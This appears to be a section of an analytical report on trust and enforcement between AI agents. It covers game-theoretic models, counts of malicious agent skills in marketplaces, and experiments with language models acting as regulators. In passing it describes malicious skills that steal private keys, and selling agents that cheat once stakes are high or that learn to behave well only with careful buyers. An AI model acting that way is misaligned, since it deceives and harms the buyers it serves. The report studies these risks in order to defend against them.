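Suppose 10 per cent of sellers are malicious, so the odds that a seller is malicious are 1 to 9, and enforcement is strong enough that opportunists keep their agreements. Non-malicious sellers deliver good files 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fail by honest error. Malicious sellers deliver good files half the time, to keep complaints down. One good delivery multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.95 and lowers the probability from 10 to 5.5 per cent. Five in a row lower it to 0.4 per cent. One bad delivery multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.05,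 or ten, and raises the probability from 10 to 53 per cent.

The chance that the seller is malicious is 53 per cent, which is above the limit of one half, so a buyer with *a* = 1 should not pay it blindly again. But there is still a 47 per cent chance that the seller made an honest mistake, so a buyer that follows this rule will drop almost as many honest sellers as malicious ones.

Now suppose that malicious sellers are patient. They fill small orders exactly as well as anyone else and wait for a large one. A good delivery is then equally likely from either kind of seller, so it doesn't change the odds, and the estimate stays at 10 per cent even after a thousand perfect small orders. In the last case in the table, only half the malicious sellers are patient.

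| What the buyer has seen on small orders | All malicious sellers impatient | Half of them patient | All of them patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One good delivery | 5.5% | 7.8% | 10% |
| Five good deliveries | 0.4% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Twenty good deliveries | almost 0% | 5.3% | 10% |
| One bad delivery | 53% | 38% | 10% |

In the mixed population, a clean record soon lets the buyer rule out the impatient cheats, but after that it stops being useful. The estimate can't fall below 5.3 per cent however long the record is, because nearly all the remaining malicious sellers are waiting for a large order. A clean record on small orders doesn't rule out opportunists that find only large orders worth cheating on, either. To predict how a seller will act on a large order, the buyer needs to know what it did when it had a lot to gain by breaching.

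A good track record can also become unreliable when the code behind it changes. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found seven abandoned code repositories that attackers could have taken over. Marketplace listings for 121 skills still pointed to them, and one of those skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations. An attacker would have inherited that skill's reputation. Even a skill whose publisher stays the same can change if it relies on outside code. Among the skills it examined, *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found 2,871 with such dependencies, and 2,830 of these had at least one that was not fixed to a particular version. Whoever maintains that code can change what the skill does after users have come to rely on it.

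### Why opportunists may behave well for a time

A good record is poor evidence of trustworthiness if opportunists can build one by cooperating for a while, but the buyer still benefits while they cooperate. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed how a small number of committed cooperators can lead opportunists to behave this way.

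Two opportunists who know which round is their last should defect from the very first round, by the backward reasoning described earlier. That reasoning holds only if each is sure that the other is an opportunist, sure that the other is sure, and so on. Kreps and colleagues relaxed this condition slightly by assuming that one side, say the buyer, believes there is a small chance, *δ*, that the seller can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise the seller is an ordinary opportunist, and both sides know how many rounds they will play.

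The proof compares what an opportunistic seller gains and loses by revealing that it isn't a tit-for-tat player. If it defects just after the buyer has cooperated, the buyer knows that it can't be playing tit-for-tat. Both then reason backward from the last round and defect until the end. The seller gains from one round of cheating but loses everything that cooperation would have earned later. The gain is the same size however many rounds remain, but the loss grows with every remaining round. Far enough from the end, the loss must be larger than the gain, so the opportunist always copies tit-for-tat there.

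The number of rounds that must remain depends on *δ*, the chance the buyer sees of the seller playing tit-for-tat. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, their formula gives 6/*δ* + 2 rounds. If the buyer sees a 10 per cent chance, an opportunistic seller will always imitate tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. If the chance is 1 per cent, the threshold is 602 rounds, so in a relationship of 10,000 rounds the seller plays tit-for-tat for more than nine tenths of the time. The total number of rounds in which either side defects is also capped, and the cap depends on *δ* but not on the length of the relationship.

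The formula guarantees nothing for a relationship of nine rounds, but it is a loose worst-case bound. Kreps and colleagues point out that in one example, their bound allows defection in the last ten rounds even when the partner is sure to play tit-for-tat, although defection should occur only in the final round.

Suppose that in the contract game no court enforces anything, 10 per cent of sellers are benign and the rest are opportunists, and each seller meets a series of buyers who can all see its record. An opportunist cheats on the final order, so with *a* = 1 a buyer enters only if it thinks the seller is at least 50 per cent likely to be benign. On the order before that, an opportunist cheats just often enough that a seller which delivers looks 50 per cent likely to be benign. A buyer accepts that risk if its estimate beforehand is at least 25 per cent. This threshold halves with each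 earlier order, to 12.5 per cent and then about 6 per cent. With 10 per cent benign sellers, opportunists therefore always deliver until four orders remain, and then cheat more and more often. If only 1 per cent of sellers were benign, opportunists would start to cheat when seven orders remained, so buyers would lose only three safe orders even though the benign share was nine tenths smaller.

The kind of committed cooperator needed depends on the game. In the contract game, a benign seller is enough, because buyers can punish cheating by staying out. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides move at once, a committed cooperator must retaliate to protect anyone, as tit-for-tat does, because cheating a partner that always cooperated would have no consequences.

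What the two sides know about each other matters even more. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can survive after the buyer finds out that the seller is an opportunist, provided the seller isn't sure that the buyer knows. The seller keeps acting honestly in the hope that the buyer still believes it, and the buyer goes along with this because it profits too. Cooperation breaks down only when the truth is common knowledge. If an operator published its selling agent's instructions, including a line telling it to cheat whenever that is profitable, the agent could no longer pretend to be honest and would lose its reason to act honestly.

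The paper also considers a weaker doubt, that the other side might simply prefer mutual cooperation to cheating. Both sides must have this doubt for long cooperation to be possible. Even then, it is only one of several possible outcomes, and it happens only if each side expects it of the other.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the original model on people and reported that it appeared to predict well. But as long as opportunists imitate committed cooperators perfectly, a buyer cannot tell from good behaviour which kind of seller it faces. Kreps and colleagues write that the other player "infers nothing" from it. After 900 good rounds, the buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller is an opportunist is the same as at the start, and an opportunist will still cheat later. The result does not cover malicious sellers, because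 the prospect of losing future trade does not deter them.

### How common are malicious add-ons?

In 2026, several groups of researchers measured the share of published skills that were malicious. This is at best a rough guide to the share of agents that are malicious, because a skill is not an agent and its publisher may not use one. None of the groups separated benign publishers from opportunistic ones.

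Liu and colleagues did the most careful checking. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran each of those in a sealed-off environment containing fake passwords and watched what it did. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 flagged skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16 per cent of those collected. The marketplaces removed all 157.

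This is a lower bound, partly because each run lasted at most a minute. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and judged 1.9 per cent of those to be missed attacks. Another 93 per cent contained triggers that had not fired during the run, so the test could not show what those skills would do.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) found a similar rate with a different method. One language model picked out the passages of each skill that most strongly attract a model's attention as instructions, and another judged those passages. The system flagged 359 of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, and reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious but could not decide on another 121. Of the confirmed skills, 82 were disguised as something useful, such as a backup tool that uploaded its user's private keys.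 In a laboratory test with planted attacks, the same settings caught only 11 of 21, so the true number of malicious skills may well be about twice as high or more.

Other counts are much higher. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills in July and August 2026, and their system rated 206 as malicious and 132 as suspicious (5.4 per cent in total). A language model made these judgements, and the researchers had not finished checking them. About a third of the skills with signs of a threat were openly offered as hacking tools, which security staff also use. The sample left out the most popular skills and those nobody used, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a rate for whole marketplaces. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* gives a figure in between, with 76 confirmed cases among 3,984 skills (1.9 per cent).

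Timing explains part of the spread in these estimates. Koi found 341 malicious skills when ClawHub was small and one campaign had just flooded it. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills among the 30,228 they collected there, or 0.16 per cent of a sample more than ten times the size of Koi's. Their stricter method accounts for some of the difference, but a single publisher can change the malicious share of a young marketplace within weeks.

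Marketplaces' own security warnings cannot be used to count malicious skills. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8 per cent of its skills, while those of two other marketplaces flagged 23 and 6 per cent. The researchers compared the flagged skill with the software project it belonged to in 2,887 cases, and only 15 (0.52 per cent) still looked suspicious. This suggests that most of the alarms were false. However, the 0.52 per cent is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills, and a skill that fits its project may still be unsafe.

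The formula for unreachable malicious sellers applies to each of these shares, *m*, if no publisher compensates users for damage and every non-malicious skill works as described. Installing a skill without checking it is then worthwhile on average only if the possible loss is less than (1 − *m*)/*m* times the gain.

| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share | Largest loss at which blind installing pays |
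|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% | about 1,030 times the gain |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | about 625 times |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | about 51 times |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 338, including suspicious | 5.4% | about 18 times |
| Koi, reported by Underhill | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | about 7 times |

Users can choose popular skills or marketplaces that screen for malicious ones, but these precautions help less than one might hope. In one of the two marketplaces that Pandey and colleagues studied, 5.8 per cent of skills in the least popular group showed signs of a threat, compared with 6.6 per cent in the most popular. In the other, the share fell from 4.6 to 2.0 per cent as downloads rose. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that say they run security checks.

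Even at the low rates, blind trust is rarely justified when the possible loss is large. At the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed, a skill that saves $10 of work is not worth installing unchecked on a computer if theft of its stored passwords could cost the owner $7,000.

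## Does stronger enforcement always make agreements safer?

The calculations so far held the shares of benign, opportunistic and malicious sellers fixed while enforcement varied. Over time, enforcement may change those shares, because it affects which sellers earn most, and others tend to copy them. Bohnet and colleagues added this effect to the contract game and found that sellers end up keeping their agreements when enforcement is strong or weak, but that honesty dies out at intermediate levels.

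The model has two types of seller, honest (benign) and opportunistic, and the buyer can tell them apart. A type's share of the population grows when its members earn more on average than the other type's. Economists say enforcement "crowds in" honesty if it makes honest agents more common and "crowds out" honesty if it makes them rarer.

### Weak, medium and strong enforcement

The two thresholds worked out earlier separate the three levels. As before, *a* = 1, *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5. A buyer gains by entering even with a known opportunist once the chance of liability, *p*, is above *a*/(1 + *a*), which is 0.5. Opportunists perform once *p* is above *b*/(*b* + *c*), which is 0.75.

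At *p* = 0.3, a buyer that enters a contract with an opportunist loses 0.4 on average, so buyers deal only with honest sellers, who earn 1 each. An opportunist would earn 1.9 from a breach, but it has no customers and so earns nothing. Honest sellers therefore become more common until no opportunists are left. Bohnet and colleagues see the same caution in lenders such as Grameen Bank, which lend to poor clients without collateral and so choose borrowers by their character.

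At *p* = 0.6, the buyer gains 0.2 on average even when the seller breaches, so it is now willing to deal with any seller. Opportunists earn 1.3 by breaching, while honest sellers still earn 1. If each type's share grows in proportion to its earnings, honest sellers fall from half the population to about 7 per cent after ten rounds of copying.

At *p* = 0.8, a breach earns only 0.9, so opportunists perform. Both types earn 1 and neither displaces the other.

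| Chance of liability | Opportunist earns | Honest seller earns | Sellers in the long run | Buyer's long-run gain per seller it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | All honest | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1 | All opportunists, who breach | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Either type, and all perform | 1 |

The harm at *p* = 0.6 takes time to appear. Suppose 30 per cent of sellers are honest and the rest are opportunists. At *p* = 0.3 the buyer deals only with the honest ones, so it gains an average of 0.3 per seller it meets. If *p* rises to 0.6, the average gain immediately rises to 0.44, because deals with opportunists become slightly profitable too. But honest sellers then start to disappear, and the gain falls towards 0.2. Had *p* stayed at 0.3, the gain would have risen towards 1.

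Raising *p* to 0.8 would have brought the gain to 1 immediately. Bohnet and colleagues count this speed as an argument for strong enforcement, since honesty takes time to spread under weak enforcement. However, weak enforcement is cheaper.

The medium range exists only if *b* is larger than *a* × *c*. If a penalty raised the seller's cost of liability from 0.5 to 1.5, the upper threshold would fall to 0.5 and meet the lower one, leaving no medium range. An enforcer that cannot catch more offenders may therefore do better to impose heavier penalties on those it catches, as long as they can pay.

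### Testing the model on people

Bohnet and colleagues tested these predictions on 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard. If the first player stayed out, both players got 50 cents, and if the second player performed, both got $1.50. After a breach, a card draw decided whether the second player was liable. If so, the second player got $1.20 and the first got $1.50. If not, the second got $2.50 and the first got 20 cents. These payoffs put the thresholds at about 0.23 and 0.77, so they tested chances of liability of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, one in each range.

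Each session began with three rounds at one of these levels and ended with six rounds at 0.1. Players did not know that the level would change. Apart from the session with fixed pairs described earlier, everyone met a new partner in each round. After every round the experimenters announced how many contracts the group had entered and how many second players had performed, but nobody saw a partner's own record. All groups should behave alike in the last six rounds if only current incentives matter, but should differ by starting level if people adapt to the conditions they have experienced.

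In those first three rounds, behaviour under medium and strong enforcement largely matched the model's predictions. Under strong enforcement, first players entered every possible contract and second players performed 86 per cent of them. Under medium enforcement, first players entered 78 of 84 possible contracts, but second players performed only 32 per cent. Under weak enforcement, first players entered about half the possible contracts, and second players performed about half of those.

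Performance then rose over the six rounds of weak enforcement, from 41 per cent of contracts in round four to 77 per cent in round nine, although a second player could expect $2.37 from breaching and only $1.50 from performing. Of the 69 second players, 33 changed from breaching to performing and never went back, 4 switched in other ways, and 32 did not change. In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between individuals, second players were more likely to perform the longer their group had been under weak enforcement.

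First players did not catch up. In round nine, 35 of the 69 still stayed out, although entering paid about $1.20 on average and staying out paid 50 cents. Entering would have paid more than staying out even if only 15 per cent of second players had performed. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that weak enforcement can become as efficient as strong enforcement, given time. One Berkeley group came fairly close, completing 7 of its 10 possible deals in round eight. But across all the groups with changing partners, players completed only 38 per cent of possible deals in the last round, less than half the rate under strong enforcement.

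The evidence that medium enforcement damaged honesty is also weaker than the overall trend suggests. The next table adds up the contracts from the final six rounds, when every group faced the same chance of liability.

| Enforcement in the first three rounds | University | Contracts performed in the last six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Berkeley | 31 of 38 (82%) |
| Weak | Harvard | 36 of 55 (65%) |
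| Medium | Berkeley | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Medium | Harvard | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Strong | Berkeley | 27 of 52 (52%) |

At Berkeley, the group that started under medium enforcement performed far less often than the group that started under weak enforcement, as the theory predicts. At Harvard, the group that started under medium enforcement performed more often. Each row has only one group, so it is hard to separate the effect of a group's history from the effect of who was in it. Medium enforcement also lasted only three rounds, which is too short to show honesty dying out.

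The experiment also lacked the mechanism that spreads honesty in the model, where honest sellers get more contracts under weak enforcement. First players had no way of picking honest partners, and a second player who breached earned more than one who performed. Bohnet and colleagues call this a conservative test, because honesty increased even without the advantage it has in the model, but something else must then have caused the increase. Perhaps second players felt they owed something to a person who had taken a risk on them, or perhaps the announced results changed their idea of what was normal.

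### How well must buyers recognise honest sellers?

Bohnet and colleagues show in an appendix that their result for weak enforcement reverses if buyers' impressions of sellers are too unreliable, because an opportunist earns more per contract than an honest seller. At *p* = 0.3, an opportunist earns 1.9 per contract and an honest seller earns 1, so honest sellers earn more overall only if they win contracts more than 1.9 times as often.

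Suppose a buyer judges sellers correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever type they are, and deals only with those that seem honest. Honest sellers then get contracts in 80 per cent of meetings and earn an average of 0.8 per meeting. Opportunists get contracts in 20 per cent of meetings and earn an average of 0.38, so honesty spreads. If the buyer is right only 60 per cent of the time, honest sellers average 0.6 and opportunists 0.76, so honesty declines. The two types earn the same when the buyer is right about 66 per cent of the time.

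Even buyers that judge sellers correctly 80 per cent of the time will not drive out every opportunist. At *p* = 0.3, entering an agreement is worthwhile if the seller is at least 29 per cent likely to be honest. Once more than about 62 per cent of all sellers are honest, even a seller that makes a bad impression is likely enough to be honest, so buyers enter agreements with everyone and the share of opportunists starts to grow. The honest share therefore settles at around 62 per cent.

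If fewer than about 9 per cent of sellers are honest, buyers will not deal even with those who make a good impression, so honest sellers earn no more than opportunists. Weak enforcement can therefore help honesty spread only where enough sellers are already honest.

### When the terms of the deal change too

The model also keeps the payoffs the same at every level of enforcement, but real buyers change their terms when courts are unreliable. Suppose a seller who breaches has a 0.3 chance of being held liable, and the buyer takes out insurance that reduces its loss from an uncompensated breach, *a*, from 1 to 0.4. Ignoring the cost of the insurance, the buyer now gains 0.02 on average from an agreement with a known opportunist, instead of losing 0.4. It therefore has less reason to choose its partners carefully, opportunists begin to earn more than honest sellers, and honesty declines where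 it would have spread without the insurance.

Holding back part of the payment until the buyer has checked the files works better, because it reduces the seller's gain from cheating as well as the buyer's loss. If *b* falls from 1.5 to 0.2 at the same time, an opportunist does slightly better by keeping the agreement, even at *p* = 0.3.

Changes in terms can also make it look as if incentives have damaged motivation when they haven't. Kvaløy and Olsen (2012), in *The Tenuous Relationship between Effort and Performance Pay*, model an employer that promises a bonus but pays it only some of the time. Workers respond to the bonus multiplied by the chance of getting it. A $100 bonus that the employer pays half the time is worth $50 on average, while a $70 bonus that it pays nine times in ten is worth $63. Workers may therefore try harder for the smaller bonus, and an observer who saw only the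 contracts might conclude that large bonuses reduce motivation. Kvaløy and Olsen call this "false crowding out".

Employers may promise more when enforcement is weaker, but only under particular assumptions about workers and their costs. This matters mainly for evidence from real workplaces, where researchers rarely know how likely an employer is to pay, whereas in laboratory experiments they set that probability themselves.

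### Do penalties change how people feel about a breach?

In Bohnet and colleagues' model, an honest agent finds breaching just as painful whether or not it must compensate its partner. Hoeppner (2024) found in *Compensation and Incentives to Breach* that this is not true of people.

In his online experiment with 510 participants, a sender could pass 4 tokens to a receiver, and the experimenter tripled them to 12. The receiver could then return 6 tokens, which left the sender with 8 in total, or only 2, which left the sender with 4. The pair could chat beforehand. After the sender had passed the tokens, the receiver could take a better offer, a counting job that cost 10 tokens to enter and paid between 10 and 41. A receiver who took the job could return only 2 tokens. Each receiver stated the lowest pay they would accept to take the job.

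Hoeppner compared four rules for cases where a receiver returned only 2 tokens. Under the first, nothing further happened. Under compensation, the receiver paid the sender 4 tokens. Under a fine, the receiver lost 4 tokens but the sender got nothing. Under what he calls recovery, the experimenter paid the sender 4 tokens and the receiver lost nothing. The profit in the table is what the receiver gained by taking the job, after any compensation or fine.

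| Rule | Profit at which half the receivers would take the job | Senders who passed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 23 tokens | 82% |
| Compensation | 11 tokens | 100% |
| Fine | about 20 tokens | 96% |
| Recovery | 22 tokens | 95% |

Compensation made receivers much more willing to leave. Half would take the job for about 21 tokens, compared with about 29 without a remedy, even though leaving now cost them 4 tokens more. Neither the fine alone nor repayment by the experimenter alone had nearly as large an effect. People seem to find a breach easier to justify if they compensate for the harm themselves.

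Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had earlier reported something similar at day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. They suggested that parents treated the fine as a price for extra care. Hoeppner notes that two later attempts to reproduce this effect gave mixed results.

Compensation made performance less certain in Hoeppner's experiment, but it guaranteed the sender 8 tokens whether or not the other player performed, which explains why every sender passed the tokens. The remedies made the most difference to senders who did not believe the chat had produced an agreement. With no remedy, only 31 per cent of them passed tokens, compared with 94 per cent when the experimenter covered their losses. Senders who believed they had an agreement nearly always passed tokens, whatever the rule.

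The danger would come from compensating victims only some of the time. If sellers feel free to back out because the law provides for damages, but most victims never collect, buyers bear the losses from the extra breaches. Victims in Hoeppner's experiment always received the full amount, so the experiment does not show how large this effect would be. He also added the recovery version only after seeing data from the other three versions.

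Penalties can reduce voluntary cooperation even after they are removed. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight experiments in which an employer offered a wage and a worker chose an effort level from 1 to 20. In some, the employer could add a fine or bonus, which could make an effort of at most 12 worthwhile for a selfish worker. When the incentive was sufficient, workers chose the effort it made worthwhile and no more. After the experimenters abolished the fines and bonuses, voluntary cooperation was still lower than among people who had never had them, and the difference was largest when the same employer and worker stayed paired throughout.

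Effort was lower mostly because employers who had used fines and bonuses offered lower wages. Workers responded to a given wage much as they had before. If the same happens between buyers and sellers, the quality of deliveries may fall after a rule change because buyers have started to offer worse terms, rather than because sellers have become less honest.

### Evidence that enforcement and trust support each other

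Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, found little benefit in weak enforcement. They ran markets of seven employers and ten workers for fifteen periods, and workers could choose any level of effort, regardless of what they had agreed. In the weakest version, employers could also break their promises about pay, and nobody could recognise a past partner. The middle version made wage promises binding. The strongest also let employers track each worker's past performance.

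Before the start, the researchers varied trust separately by showing employers real examples of how either trustworthy or untrustworthy workers had behaved in earlier sessions.

In the weakest version, the employers' initial trust made no difference. They promised high wages and paid low ones, and workers soon stopped making an effort. When wages were binding, trusting employers paid more and got more effort, but the advantage faded as they learned that high wages were not profitable on average. When they could also see workers' records, trusting employers gave high wages to those who had performed well before, and the gains were large and lasted until near the end. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start and never learned which workers would have worked harder for more. Better enforcement therefore achieved little among people who did not trust each other.

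This is evidence against the idea that weak enforcement makes people more honest, but it does not contradict all of Bohnet and colleagues' theory. The theory requires buyers to recognise honest sellers, and in the weakest version of Bartling and colleagues' market, the buyers, who were employers, could not. The experiment also did not test the medium range of enforcement, because its three versions differ in the tools employers have, not in the chance that a court will punish a breach. Even in the strongest version, no one fined a worker for making too little effort. The improvement came from employers being able to tell workers apart and make promises that workers believed.

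Other results suggest that even inadequate penalties can do some good. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* reports an experiment with fines too small to make cooperation the selfish choice, roughly the situation that Bohnet and colleagues warn about. Cooperation still rose significantly, perhaps because the fines drew attention to misbehaviour. The experiment measured the fines' effect only while they were in force, so it cannot rule out a slow decline in honesty afterwards.

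Strong incentives may even build good habits. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an experiment by Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand in which some participants first played repeated games where cooperation paid well, and others played games where it did not. The first group later gave away more money in a different game, where generosity earned them nothing. If habits form in this way, a population that has lived under strong enforcement may remain fairly honest for a while after enforcement weakens.

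These experiments show that people's behaviour depends on more than the current penalty, but they do not establish that medium enforcement is generally the worst kind. The strongest part of Bohnet and colleagues' case is still the arithmetic. If buyers will deal with anyone and cheating pays, honest sellers earn less than cheats, so any person or process that copies the most successful sellers will copy cheating.

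### What could change the mix of AI agents?

All of this evidence comes from people, so applying it to AI agents is an inference. In Bohnet and colleagues' account, people unconsciously drift towards preferences that are successful and common around them. Among AI agents, some other process would have to spread profitable behaviour. Companies using the agents may drop those that bring in little money and run more copies of those that bring in a lot. Developers might also retrain their agents to do more of whatever earned a high score.

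The effect of retraining depends heavily on what the score measures. At *p* = 0.6, training a selling agent on its profit per deal would favour breaching, which earns 1.3 instead of 1, even if nobody at the company wanted the agent to cheat. At *p* = 0.3, a breach earns 1.9 per deal but loses customers if buyers can recognise cheats. A score based on a whole year's profit would include that loss and favour honesty, while a score for each deal alone would omit it and favour cheating. With per-deal scoring, weak enforcement would therefore crowd out honesty here too.

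The changes could also happen much faster among AI agents than among people. An operator can rewrite the instructions of a thousand selling agents in an afternoon, and if many companies build their agents on the same model, retraining that model once could shift a large part of the market. The early period when medium enforcement seems to work might then be very short.

Some forces would slow or block the process. A developer whose reputation would suffer if its model were caught cheating has a reason to keep the model honest, even when cheating would be profitable in a single deal. The payoffs in the contract game do not include this reputational damage. A trained agent, however, may learn to behave well with buyers that look carefully and cheat the rest, rather than become consistently honest or dishonest. Its good conduct under weak enforcement would then last only as long as buyers stayed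 careful. The process may not affect malicious agents at all, because an operator that wants to do harm will keep running them even if they earn little.

Buying agents would adapt as well. At *p* = 0.6, a buying agent gains at least 0.2 on average from every deal, so training on profit does not reward it for learning which sellers are honest. If *p* then fell to 0.3, perhaps because sellers had moved to a country whose courts are harder to use, the agent would lose 0.4 on average on each deal with an opportunist, and most sellers might be opportunists by then.

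## Who has reason to enforce agreements, and does it work on AI agents?

So far the chance of liability, *p*, has been fixed, regardless of what enforcement costs. But an enforcer can save money by not punishing breaches, so *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) treats the enforcer as a player with its own interests.

### Users, developers and regulators

Their evolutionary game model has populations of users, developers and regulators, and each game has one player from each. The user chooses whether to adopt an AI system, the developer whether to follow the safety rules when building it, and the regulator whether to enforce those rules. Players tend to copy members of their own population who earn more.

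Adopting a safe system is worth 4 to the user. Adopting an unsafe one is worth a fraction *ε* of that, and *ε* is negative if the system does more harm than good. The developer earns 4 if the user adopts, pays 0.5 extra to build safely, and loses 1.5 if it builds unsafely and the regulator enforces. The regulator receives 4 in funding if the user adopts, for instance from a tax on sales. Enforcing costs it 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5. The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts and *ε* is −0.1.

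| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer and an enforcing regulator still bear their costs.

The regulator earns more by not enforcing, whatever the developer does, so enforcement dies out. Developers then earn 4 by cutting corners and 3.5 by building safely, so they cut corners, and users stop adopting their systems because unsafe systems harm them. If *ε* is positive, however, users keep adopting the unsafe systems. Raising the fine, even to 100, makes no difference because no regulator imposes it.

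When all users adopt, developers build safely only if more than a third of regulators enforce, because the fine is three times the cost of safety. The share of regulators that enforce has the same role here as *p* in the contract game.

One remedy is for governments to reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, regulators gain from enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. But once most developers comply, there are too few unsafe ones left to make enforcement worthwhile, so regulators stop enforcing and developers start cutting corners again. In some of Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, this cycle never ends.

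### Users who look at the regulator's record

The other remedy is conditional trust, in which users adopt a system only if its regulator has a good public record. If all users do this and developers comply, a regulator that stops enforcing still saves 0.5 but loses its funding of 4, so enforcing leaves it 3.5 better off. Developers then build safely to avoid the fine, and users can adopt their systems.

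Conditional trust can also emerge when no regulator enforces. Users who insist on a good record then lose nothing, because they don't adopt, so they can become more common by chance. Once they make up more than a seventh of all users, a regulator that starts enforcing earns more than regulators that don't, even if every developer is still unsafe. In simulations with 100 players in each population, conditional trust led to safe development and adoption whether or not regulators received a reward.

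If enforcing costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator that enforces ends up 1 worse off, because enforcing brings in only 4. Records are then poor and users stay away. A reward for catching unsafe developers can make enforcing worthwhile, but only while there are unsafe developers to catch. When records are poor, conditional trust may even leave users worse off than blind adoption. With an *ε* of 0.2, a user who blindly adopts an unsafe system still gets 0.8, while a user who insists on a good record gets nothing.

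Testing advanced AI is plausibly expensive, because it requires costly hardware and specialists whom the developers also want to hire. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to test AI systems and help users find out which regulators' methods are reliable.

Their conditional model leaves out users who adopt without checking the record. If we add them, a regulator that stops enforcing loses only the users who do check. So if developers comply, the regulator does better by enforcing as long as the share of users who check is greater than the cost of regulating divided by the funding. With funding of 4, that threshold is one user in eight at a cost of 0.5, and half of users at a cost of 2.

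A minority of careful users can therefore protect everybody, but the others have no reason to be careful too. While regulators enforce, a user who adopts without checking records gains as much as a careful one, and slightly more if checking takes time. If users copy whoever gains most, careful users become rarer until regulators can stop enforcing without being worse off.

### From AI products to agreements between agents

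The model is about whether users can trust the developer of an AI product. It doesn't describe two agents that have made an agreement. It also treats trust as a single decision to adopt the product, a simplification that *Trust or Check?* (2026) criticises in this line of work. But a marketplace where agents trade has similar players, with a buying agent, a selling agent and an operator that is supposed to expel cheats.

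Suppose the operator earns a $4 fee on each translation order and spends $0.50 per order on sampling deliveries and investigating complaints. If buyers come regardless, it can drop the checks and keep the $0.50. If buyers avoid marketplaces with bad records, dropping the checks loses it the $4 fee on each order they take elsewhere. If a proper check costs $5 because somebody has to read all the files, the operator won't pay for it even if buyers leave.

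Parts of the model don't apply to agreements between buyers and sellers. The model's regulator only fines developers, while the court in the contract game also compensates the buyer. The model's users can't see an individual developer's record, but a buyer can often see a seller's. Fines also don't deter malicious sellers, so the operator would have to exclude them.

*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models an institution that enforces agreements between two firms. Each firm chooses between a lucrative technology and an ordinary one, and together they do best if they choose differently. They can agree beforehand on which firm will take the lucrative technology and compensate the other, but either can then break the agreement. The institution has a limited budget for rewarding firms that keep agreements or punishing firms that break them.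 Rewards produced more coordination than punishments at every budget, and their advantage was especially clear when the budget was small.

The institution could also reward firms just for signing. In the version with the larger gain from the lucrative technology, firms coordinated less as the institution spent more of its reward budget on signing. When it spent nearly all of the budget this way, coordination almost disappeared, presumably because too little was left to make keeping the agreement worthwhile.

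The comparison between rewards and punishments depends on the assumption that each unit spent on either one changes a firm's payoff by one unit. In many experiments, a punishment costs the target three times what the punisher pays, which would favour punishment. An institution must also pay a reward every time a firm complies, but it pays for a punishment only when a firm doesn't.

### Language models in the three roles

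Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the user, the developer and the regulator. All three players in a game were either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. They read the payoffs and chose without talking to one another. No player copied more successful ones, so the experiment shows how these models choose when they see the payoffs, not how a population would evolve.

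In games played only once and without conditional trust, GPT-4o usually chose not to adopt when it played the user. As a regulator, it enforced more often when the reward for catching unsafe developers was higher. Mistral Large behaved much the same way when regulating reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly. When regulating reduced that payoff more, it mostly adopted as a user, complied as a developer and enforced as a regulator.

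Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two language models. GPT-4o became more trusting and more compliant whether the cost of regulation was low or high. The evolutionary model predicts this result at the low cost but predicts failure at the high cost. With Mistral Large, users stayed away, developers didn't comply and regulators didn't enforce the rules, even at the low cost.

The GPT-4o result also did not hold up when the setup changed. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one of the players a personality, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user, most games with either GPT-4o or Mistral Large ended without trust. Over ten rounds with the same partners, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first, then less, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. The paper is inconsistent about repeated play under conditional trust, describing Mistral Large as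 mostly trusting in its results but saying in its discussion that users would not trust.

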